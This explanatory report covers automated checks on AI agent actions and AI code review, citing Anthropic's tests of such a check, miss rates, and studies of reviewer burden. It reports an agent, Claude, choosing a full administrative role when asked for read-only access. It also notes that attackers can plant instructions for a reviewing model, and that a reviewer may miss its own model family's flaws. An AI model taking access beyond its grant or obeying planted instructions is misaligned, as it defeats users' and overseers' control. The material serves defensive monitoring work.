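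In Anthropic's first tests, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. An instruction to "restore the report" could lead to the same error, because the broad storage grant does restore it.

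The check did far better than the paid testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6%.

In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The check compared the role with the request and blocked the change. This case resembles the storage example, except that the request stated how much access to give. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

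*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, but concedes that a reviewing model may overlook the kinds of flaw that its own model family tends to produce. It proposes using models specialised in security for the final check. It also warns that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing model in the change itself.

Models may be better at spotting invented details than at judging architecture. In Shaw's comparison, a model's judgements of the scenarios matched the three practitioners' consensus 94.4% of the time on whether a scenario contained invented details, but only 27.8% of the time on whether the architecture made sense. The effect of a permission often depends on the architecture, so a company might use a model to check facts, such as whether a policy exists and what it covers, and have an engineer judge the permission's effect.

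Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce people's work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 82% had used AI for review, but the results did not support the idea that AI removes the difficulty of handling more changes.

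A company can test its own reviewers, human or automatic, much as Anthropic tested the paid testers. It could occasionally submit a pull request with a known excessive grant, make sure the change can never be deployed, and record who objects. Repeating the test at quiet and busy times would show how much its reviewers miss as the queue grows.
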